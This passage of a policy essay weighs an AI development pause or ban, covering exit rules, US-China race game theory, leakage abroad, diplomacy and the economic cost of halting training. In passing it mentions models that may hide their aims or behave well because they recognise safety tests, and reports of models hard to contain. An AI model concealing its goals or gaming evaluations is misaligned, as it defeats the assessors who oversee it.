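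Bostrom makes a stronger version of this objection. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the system they are worried about, with weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he concludes that in many cases the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it. If the reports that some unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain are right, that assumption is dangerous and it is safer to pause before training.

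A pause may also favour less careful developers. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, which summarises the debate, includes the objection that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey. This was a serious problem for the voluntary pause that campaigners wanted that year. A law would also bind careless American companies, but not foreign ones. Belrose expected some researchers to work remotely for laboratories abroad, and expected illegal laboratories at home to rent foreign chips. Safety research might suffer too if officials had to check that each project wouldn't also make AI more capable before approving it.

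### Dangers that advanced AI might have reduced

A safe superintelligence might protect people from other catastrophes, so a delay leaves them exposed for longer. McAleese tried to weigh this harm against the benefit of more time for alignment research. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the combined risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats at about 0.003 percentage points a year. On those figures, a year's delay reduces the risk by about 300 times as much as it adds.

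New technologies are a bigger concern. Ord's risk estimates for engineered pandemics and other future inventions add up to about 8% over a century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so delay would still be worthwhile until alignment research became less than a twelfth as productive as McAleese assumed. But the risk could be much higher than average in the few years around the invention of a cheap, deadly weapon. McAleese concluded that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise even though a delay of a year might help.

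His one-point estimate was a guess, and little is known about how much a year of safety research would lower the risk. In Gan's scenario it lowers the risk by 35 points. Since 2022 AI has also become one of the other dangers, because people can use it for hacking and biological design. Most proposed bans would leave existing models in use, and Bostrom warns that a pause prolongs exposure to the harm they can do. But a ban might also prevent the development of more dangerous tools, an effect that McAleese's comparison leaves out.

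### A pause that never ends

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and reject a later pause that they need. An exemption for national security could move AI into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Some temporary bans have ended quickly, while others have become permanent. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms in 1974 and lifted it within about a year. Germany's 2011 shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. An AI ban may be more like the German case if the law demands proof of safety, because researchers might never be able to rule out that a model is hiding its aims during testing. Officials would then have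 another reason to delay lifting the ban, since computing power built up in the meantime could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

A very long ban also needs increasingly intrusive enforcement, as the 16-chip row in the table suggests. Belrose cites an essay by Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) warning that a worldwide regime strong enough to maintain an indefinite pause could become a permanent tyranny. This objection applies much less to a national moratorium of a few years. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause of no fixed length, answers in *Mitigating pause failures* that governments can reduce the risk by stating in advance when development may resume.

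### Four ways to end a ban

| Exit rule | Who decides | What evidence would suffice | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The legislature, in advance | None | Time runs out before the research is finished |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | Researchers and voters, through a process the law must define | Broad agreement that development is safe, and strong public support | Either group withholds agreement indefinitely, or campaigners distort the debate |
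| Approval by a regulator | An agency, probably relying on outside assessors | Tests and arguments that put the risk below a legal limit | The tests mislead, or the agency is too close to companies or too hostile to them |
| None | A later legislature | Whatever persuades it | The ban outlives the danger, or a new majority repeals it in a hurry |

A fixed end date limits the cost of a ban and lets companies plan when to resume, but the ban would end on that date regardless of what researchers had learned. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, an approach PauseAI now explicitly rejects. A legislature could instead make the ban lapse unless it votes to renew it. This would make a permanent ban less likely, but safety would depend on the politics at the time of each vote.

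The Statement on Superintelligence would require both scientific consensus and public consent before a ban could end. Neither is close, and both are hard to define. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A law would have to specify how small that minority must become and which poll question would measure public consent.

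A regulator can respond to evidence about a particular system. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each company at, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Under that cap, a company could still pose a risk of about 11% over a year.

Assessors would also struggle to tell whether a company was under the cap. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% risk would almost never pass five such tests in a row, while one with a 20% risk would do so about a third of the time and one with a 10% risk 59% of the time. Assessors could therefore identify a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one. Real tests could be even less informative if models behave well because they recognise them. Even so, Bostrom finds that responding to imperfect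 tests works better than a fixed delay, as long as decision-makers are willing to act on bad results.

A ban without an exit rule suits people who never want superintelligence, but some supporters of such a ban do want it eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the end of the moratorium on advanced AI depends on a regulator, while the ban on superintelligence has no exit rule.

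An international pause could also collapse before anyone met its exit condition. Because computing power keeps growing, a country that cheats later in the pause can overtake the others faster, leaving them less time to respond. In an illustrative example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), also by Gan, cooperation remains in both countries' interest for only 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Plan A's pause at the level of top human experts is supposed to last five years.

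## Does it help if only one country stops?

Opponents of a unilateral ban say that it would be useless or even harmful. Other countries would carry on, and sooner or later one of them would build the system that the first country feared. If people lost control of that system, the country that stopped would still be in danger, and if they kept control, a rival would hold the most powerful technology in the world. Either way, the country that stopped would have no say in how carefully the others build.

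James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, used this argument against the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, he cited the announcement by the head of Alibaba, a Chinese company, of a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

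The R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, also appeals to competition with China, though mainly to argue against government ownership of AI companies. It thinks more private innovation is the best answer to foreign rivals. David Sacks has warned that America could lose its lead through overregulation. Neither was discussing a ban, but a ban would restrict private AI development far more than the policies they criticized.

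The objection that a country stopping alone would lose its lead and still face the danger assumes two different futures. The danger arrives anyway only if people can't control advanced AI. In that case winning is worth nothing, so losing the lead matters most if people can control it. A government that doesn't know which future it faces has to weigh both, and the answer depends on how likely a loss of control is and how much worse it would be than coming second.

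### How far ahead is the United States?

Most recent estimates put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Western experts generally say about six (Volz and Metz 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). In June, Sacks said six to nine (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In late November, Ahmed wrote that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

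Others think China has nearly caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, but the Chinese state owns the newspaper. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) cites a Stanford University report with similar findings. The AP article also reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world for model intelligence shortly after its release in July.

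These figures are compatible, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close. But they mostly compare models that the public can use. If Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back much stronger models, as their employees told Axios in November, the true lead may be longer. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

### What a ban would delay

Suppose American companies would build a dangerously capable system in 24 months, and Chinese companies are six months behind. If America stops and China continues at its present pace, the system arrives after 30 months. The ban delays it by six months, which is the size of America's lead.

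The delay would be longer if an American stop also slowed China, as Kokotajlo expects. If Chinese companies slowed by a third, they would need 45 months, and the delay would be 21 months. The effect on the rival's pace could therefore matter much more than the size of the lead. Nobody has measured that effect. China has caught up despite restrictions on chips, which suggests that much of its progress is its own, but its companies have always had American models and research to learn from. They might also speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead.

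After an American ban, mainly Chinese developers would need to spend the extra time on safety. American researchers could publish everything they learned but could not make a Chinese company apply it.

By the same arithmetic, a ban in a country behind the frontier would cause almost no delay. If Canada banned large training runs, American and Chinese companies would still build the dangerous system on the same date. A British ban would do little more, since Google could move DeepMind's work from London to California. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, so banning training there would change little, but the country could slow the whole field by refusing to export the machines that make advanced chips.

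China is also behind the frontier, but a Chinese stop would matter more than a Canadian one because the American government would lose its main reason to hurry. American companies could still reach the dangerous system in 24 months.

### A model of two governments

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out when stopping serves a country's own interest. Their model has two states, one of which may be ahead. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model has five quantities:

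- *C* is the harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Both states suffer it, whoever builds the system.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 it gets nothing.
- Δ (delta) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means that the two are level.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less an advantage in capability decides who wins.
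- *s* is the chance that a state keeps control of the superintelligence it builds. The paper sets it at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15% risk of catastrophe based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold. If the two states are otherwise evenly matched, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%.

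Suppose two states are evenly matched, a safe win is worth *W* = 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has a 50% chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe, so pausing is worth 0.5. If it races instead, it wins 81.8% of the time, but each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two options are equal when *C* is about 1.6, and pausing is better when *C* is higher.

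If the rival races, a state gets 0.425 − 0.15*C* by racing too and 0.182 − 0.1226*C* by pausing, so pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

The second threshold is so much higher because pausing alone barely reduces the danger. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, since the rival now wins four times out of five and is no more careful than before. The pausing state's chance of a safe win drops from 42.5% to 18%.

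The general formulas for the leader are:

- Pause if the rival also pauses: *C* > *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: *C* > *sW*(1 − *P*)(e^*B* − 1) / (1 − *s*) − 1

The follower's formulas use *P* in place of 1 − *P*. The table shows the results for three sizes of lead, with the other values unchanged. Each entry in the last four columns is the value of *C* above which that state pauses.

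| Lead (Δ) | Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Leader, if the follower pauses | Leader, if the follower races | Follower, if the leader pauses | Follower, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Pauses at any *C* | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the country ahead more willing to stop, because it can slow down and still have a fair chance of winning, but it makes the country behind less willing, because racing is its best hope of catching up.

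With *C* at 8.9, a government choosing between a safe defeat and a gamble that ends in either a safe win or catastrophe would gamble only if the risk of catastrophe were below about 10%. With *C* at 1.6, it would accept a risk of up to 39%. Someone who takes catastrophe to mean human extinction might easily put *C* at 100, and on these assumptions would want their country to pause whatever the rival did.

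Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds":

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. Between equals, this happens when *C* is below 1.6.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race. Between equals, this covers values of *C* from 1.6 to 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, and neither can gain by changing its mind.
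- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Critics of a unilateral ban fear subversion most. In the model, it occurs only when the lead is fairly large and the fear of catastrophe is moderate. At Δ = 0.2, for example, it occurs when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. At Δ = 0.1 it doesn't occur at all, because any danger great enough to make the leader pause alone is also great enough to make the follower join it. A lead of six to nine months can't be converted into a value of Δ, so Washington can't use the model to determine which row of the table it is in.

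The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two figures for equals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2. In practice σ measures how much luck matters, and nobody knows its value. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas somebody always does.

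The model also gives both governments the same *C*, an assumption the authors suggest relaxing in future work. They argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing opinion polls, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 summit, and the safety institutes that followed. (Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute.) This evidence shows concern, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat by a rival. President Trump, who says the dangers won't happen, would see little reason to pause even if China did.

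### Slowing down and giving up

In this model, a state that pauses still develops superintelligence, but more slowly and with perfect safety, and it can win. If the states are equal, one that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning, and the threshold of 8.9 depends on that chance.

A country that permanently gave up superintelligence would have no chance of winning. Its payoff would be −0.15*C*, against 0.425 − 0.15*C* for racing. The risk of catastrophe is 15% in both cases, so racing is better by 0.425 no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The model therefore supports a slowdown combined with safety work, but not a permanent unilateral ban on superintelligence like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

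The result changes if one country's decision makes others more careful. Suppose that a rival took more time because it no longer had a competitor, and its risk of catastrophe fell from 15% to 10%. Giving up would then be the better choice once *C* exceeded 8.5. A permanent ban in one country is worthwhile only if it leads rivals to slow down, take more care, or stop too.

### Other models of the race

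Whether a country should stop alone depends partly on what kind of game the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises not to race are then worth little without enforcement. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, starts from this model. According to Roussel and colleagues, it also includes governments' beliefs about the costs and timing of AGI, and the returns from AI investment along the way. A country that stops alone starts losing those returns on the first day, so it loses more than a model that counts only the final outcome would show.

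Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman disagree in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop than race as long as it believes the other will stop too. They also argue that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, which is the usual reason given for racing, then a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival gets there. A larger expected advantage strengthens that reason and makes the race more dangerous.

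In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equally matched rivals face a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. The dispute is therefore partly about how bad governments think a loss of control would be, and diplomats might change governments' views by sharing evidence of the danger. Sharing information about progress may help less, because in an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, knowing more about a rival's progress can lead developers to take less care.

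*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. It expects any state that makes a bid for AI dominance to face sabotage by its rivals, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. A country that stopped its own development could therefore threaten to disable a rival's project instead of accepting defeat. But the paper doesn't recommend stopping, and it also calls for the United States to stay competitive. A country relying on sabotage would have to detect the dangerous project in time and be willing to risk a war. Sabotage would also become harder each year if the country's own AI, including the AI it used for hacking and defence, fell further behind.

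### Where the companies and researchers would go

A ban could also create new rivals if the banned work moves to countries that don't yet have their own AI companies. The leakage rate is the share of the banned activity that reappears abroad. If it is 100%, the ban delays development only by the time the move takes.

Moving might not take long. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to get its first 100,000-chip data centre running in Memphis in 2024, in a former factory. A company with enough money and a friendly host government might be training again within a year, especially if it had already ordered chips for delivery abroad.

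Researchers can quickly move abroad, though the United States has some means of stopping its own citizens from working on AI there. In October 2022 it barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and it could write a similar rule for AI training. Such a rule would not bind foreign researchers who went home.

Investors would look abroad too. A rule that took effect in January 2025 bars Americans from investing in Chinese companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not cover companies in Britain or the Gulf states. Customers can also cause leakage. If a ban let Americans keep using AI but stopped American companies from training better models, many users would eventually pay for foreign ones, and their money would help fund the next training run abroad.

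American companies and their staff would probably not move to China in large numbers, because US law already restricts sending chips and money there. They would be more likely to move to friendly countries. The US government could manage that more easily, because it could refuse to license exports of advanced chips to any country that took in the banned work. It has no similar leverage over companies that are already Chinese.

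Leakage also depends on how broad the ban is. A law against superintelligence alone would give most companies little reason to leave, since they could keep training and selling ordinary models. The few that cared most about building superintelligence would be the most likely to leave.

### Can the first country bring others along?

Supporters of acting first reply that rivals may not simply carry on. Roussel and colleagues' model gives this some support. Both states choose at the same moment in the model, but suppose the leader pauses first and the follower can see this and respond. The leader then only needs the follower to prefer a joint pause to overtaking it, and no longer has to fear catastrophe enough to pause alone. Between equals, the follower prefers a joint pause when *C* is above 1.6, far below the 8.9 needed for a state to pause while its rival races. Pausing first would therefore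 be enough to bring about a joint pause throughout the Trust world.

But then the rival's value of *C* is the one that matters. An American president who was terrified of losing control would achieve little by stopping if China's leaders did not share that fear. The rival must also be able to check that the stop is real, and must respond before the race is over.

Nuclear testing provides an example on each side of this question. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Within two months, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Both countries could detect most of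 each other's tests from far away, but an AI training run is much harder to detect.

Kennedy's stop was conditional, which is an advantage in bargaining. A country that gives up AI permanently has nothing left to offer in return for a rival's restraint. One that will resume unless its rival also stops can still bargain, and it loses less if the rival refuses. With a lead of six months, the United States could stop for three and still be ahead if China ignored it, provided American companies could restart quickly. But three months might not be enough to persuade Beijing and would leave little time to negotiate.

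Export controls could give the United States more time. Volz and Metz describe chips as the country's one undeniable advantage over China, and it could keep restricting chip exports even after its own companies stopped developing advanced AI. Chinese leaders might see this as an attempt to keep China behind, and spend more on making their own chips. The obvious concession would be to relax the controls if China also stopped, but China would then have more chips if the agreement failed. An American ban would also leave chipmakers without some of their biggest customers, so they would press harder for permission to sell to China.

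### Where diplomacy stands

Neither the United States nor China has offered to stop. They last held official AI talks in 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. American officials hoped to have a working group, with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, in place before Xi visited Washington in September. After many delays, AI became one item in a meeting about trade and other issues. Sam Altman suggested that both leaders should get the Nobel peace prize for an AI deal, which he thought would be "like a one-page document".

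The September summit produced less than that. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The name "super intelligence" dialogue is misleading, because the two leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

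Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury secretary, they did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi's position weakens the claim that China would refuse even to discuss the danger, but it is not evidence that he would accept a limit on Chinese models. Because China is behind, it has more to gain than America from any rule that slows the leading country.

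The G20, a group of major economies, offers another route. The United States held the presidency in 2026 and planned to press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Britain takes over in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four aims:

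- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. But none of the four aims would require a country to stop training models, or even to slow down. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Britain is seeking an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Supporters of a first move recommend the opposite. Britain's approach makes some sense for a country behind the frontier, because its own restraint would do little to delay advanced AI.

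Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Independent checks may be the hardest part for Washington to accept. The Trump administration might agree to them if each country inspected its own developers, but it has already rejected international control of the technology.

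## What would a ban cost in its first years?

A country that stopped alone would face economic costs within days, long before it knew whether any rival would follow. A ban only on superintelligence would leave most spending in place, at least for a while. An American ban on large training runs is the more useful case to examine because it would directly curb the investment boom, even if people could keep their chatbots.

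### How the shock would spread

AI laboratories rent much of their computing power from large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. As soon as a training ban took effect, the laboratories would have far more capacity than they could lawfully use. They would switch some of it to running existing models and try to get out of paying for the rest. With chips standing idle, the cloud companies would order fewer new ones and cancel data centres they had not yet built.

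The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032. That averages about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger effort than building the railways, the electricity grid or the internet, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulating AI* attributes more than 1 percentage point of US growth in 2025 to AI-related spending. If that figure includes imported equipment, the benefit to US output is smaller. When a US company imports a $30,000 chip, investment rises by $30,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount as an import because GDP counts only domestic production. If half of the extra spending went to imports, it added only about half a point to growth.

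A contribution to growth measures only how much spending rose during the year, but a ban would threaten all of the spending. If companies cancelled spending worth 3.6% of GDP, American output would fall directly by 1.8% if half of that money would have gone on imports, and by 0.9% if three-quarters would have. These import shares are assumptions, though the true share is probably large. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

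Share prices would react before any of this appeared in the statistics. In October 2025 the typical AI company's shares cost 31 times its expected annual earnings, against 19 for the wider US index, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* Investors pay that much only if they expect profits to grow quickly, and a ban would undermine that expectation. American households are also more exposed than they were in the dot-com crash. The total value of US shares has risen from 132% of annual output in 2001 to 226%, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026). A market-wide fall of 28% would now destroy wealth equal to 63% of a year's output, whereas the same fall in 2001 would have destroyed 37%.

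Lenders would be affected next, because companies increasingly borrow to build. Georgieva, the IMF's head, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, has risen from under 1% to 10% in two years. The Bank of England puts their AI-related bonds at about 8% of the 2026 total, or more than $305 billion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

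AI companies also finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Suppose a chipmaker invests in a laboratory, the laboratory promises to rent a data centre full of that chipmaker's products, and the data centre's owner borrows against the promise. Under a training ban, the laboratory would no longer need the capacity, the owner would struggle to repay the loan, and the chipmaker would lose future orders and much of the value of its stake.

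Pension funds and insurers have put more of their money into assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they rely heavily on the same asset managers, so many might have to sell at the same time. Banks look sturdier, but in the IMF's latest stress test, which was not about AI bans, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require. That share was 18% a year earlier.

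Tax receipts would fall along with profits, bonuses and share prices. US federal receipts from individual income tax fell by about a fifth between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com crash, though tax cuts caused part of that. California would be especially vulnerable because it depends heavily on taxes on capital gains and share-based pay. So would places such as Loudoun County in Virginia, which gets a large part of its revenue from taxing data centre equipment.

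Construction workers would probably lose their jobs first, since building a data centre takes far more people than running one. Electricians could find other work fairly easily if utilities kept expanding the grid. Many of the lost manufacturing jobs would be in Taiwan and South Korea. A ban could help or hurt programmers, since laboratories would need fewer of them but coding assistants would stop improving. Georgieva cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI. A training ban might keep that decline from getting steeper, but it would not reverse it while people could still use existing models.

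### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor, published a model of the stock-market shock on his website, Bayesian Investor. He was worried about his own shares and also wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

In McCluskey's scenario, governments alarmed by job losses and accidents decide in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028 until 2030, an international agency limits development to roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. McCluskey doesn't try to predict how the agency would enforce this. He assumes the agency slows progress fivefold, cuts spending on training by 90% and slows other high-performance computing by 15%. Idle training chips make computing cheaper, which leads to more inference and recovers some of the lost revenue. After the pause, AI improves at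 half the speed it would have reached without regulation.

The model projects AI companies' revenue to 2040 with and without the pause. Revenue is $930 billion in 2027, then rises to $1.52 trillion in 2028 without a pause or falls to $911 billion with one. Investors then reprice shares based on the growth and interest rates they expect. They briefly overreact, as they become more cautious and some have to sell shares they bought with borrowed money. In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, immediately falls 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6% a year later.

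| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole index | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

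By the end of the first year, companies outside AI have almost recovered. One reason may be that they can borrow more cheaply. McCluskey expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one.

Across the assumptions he tested, the immediate fall in the index ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%. It is smallest if AI is one important technology among several and most of its value comes from existing models, and largest if AI drives nearly all growth and the next gains require new training runs. The length of the pause makes little difference, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. Investors care more about how fast AI improves afterward. The index falls 24.5% if AI then improves at three-quarters of its unregulated speed, and 30.3% if it improves at only 30% of that speed.

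All these losses depend on investors having already priced in extraordinary growth. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, the economy's growth rate would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, which he describes mainly as a guess about what markets will believe in 2028. If investors expect less growth than that in 2028, they have less to lose. He also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they are, people would blame the pause for a crash that was coming anyway.

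The model's implied loss in AI companies' value is about $840 trillion, more than 11 times the value of the whole index, so the headline fall of 27.8% can't follow directly from it. That estimate is best read as one informed investor's judgment, which a program helped make consistent.

McCluskey also models an international pause, but a ban by the United States alone would distribute the losses differently. Chipmakers might lose less, because they could still sell to laboratories abroad if export controls allowed it, while American laboratories might lose more, because foreign rivals could overtake them. A laboratory that moved abroad might save its shareholders some money, but the United States would still lose the investment and the tax revenue.

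Share prices could begin to fall well before a ban became law. Posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) reports that two days after the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, a sell-off in technology shares spread around the world as investors worried about stricter regulation and slower data-centre growth. Investors already had doubts about the returns on AI spending, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the election.

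### What official scenarios say

The IMF has modelled a collapse in AI investment, though not a ban. Its October 2025 scenario combined a moderate fall in AI share prices with tighter credit, and reduced global growth by 0.4% relative to the forecast. In a harsher scenario from October 2026, AI investment drops sharply and asset prices fall heavily. Posttoday reports that this leaves world output 1.1% below the forecast in 2028, and US output 1.8% below. The forecast already assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate.

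凤凰网 gives a different figure for the bust, a fall of up to 1.3 percentage points in world growth in 2028. That is a change in one year's growth rate, while the 1.1% compares the level of output with the forecast. In the scenario, AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose faith. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a prediction.

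The Bank of England worries most about how losses would spread. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is now more likely to reach others. In late 2025, according to The Edge Singapore, the Bank had described how losses would affect the British economy. Falling share prices would make households poorer, so they would spend less, and losses on loans to AI companies would raise borrowing costs for companies in general.

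Losses from a legal ban would spread in the same way as losses from a burst bubble, but a ban differs in ways that could make it cheaper or more expensive. A bubble bursts because customers want less AI than investors expected. Under a training ban, demand would stay the same, and AI companies would no longer have to spend billions on the next model. Some might become more profitable for a while, unless competition from free open-weight models drove prices down.

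After a bust, however, new owners can buy the equipment cheaply and use it for any purpose. Companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and later internet businesses benefited from the excess. A ban would forbid the use that made AI chips so valuable, so buyers would pay less for them than they would after a bust. Investors also know that a bust ends once prices have fallen far enough, whereas the end of a ban may depend on a regulator or a future election. And a government fighting a slump could not encourage new AI investment without abandoning the ban.

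A bust and a ban could also have the same cause. The IMF notes that confidence in AI might collapse if people lost control of an advanced system or used one in a devastating cyberattack. The governments McCluskey describes also act only after serious accidents. If an accident led to both a bust and a ban, part of the fall in share prices would have happened without the ban, and only the rest would be a cost of the ban. A ban that prevented such an accident would also prevent the crash that the accident would have caused.

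### Would halting AI stop the US economy?

A loss of 1.8% by 2028 amounts to less than one year's growth for the US economy, which the IMF expects to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. On the official figures, some opponents of a halt greatly exaggerate when they say it would mean stopping the US economy.

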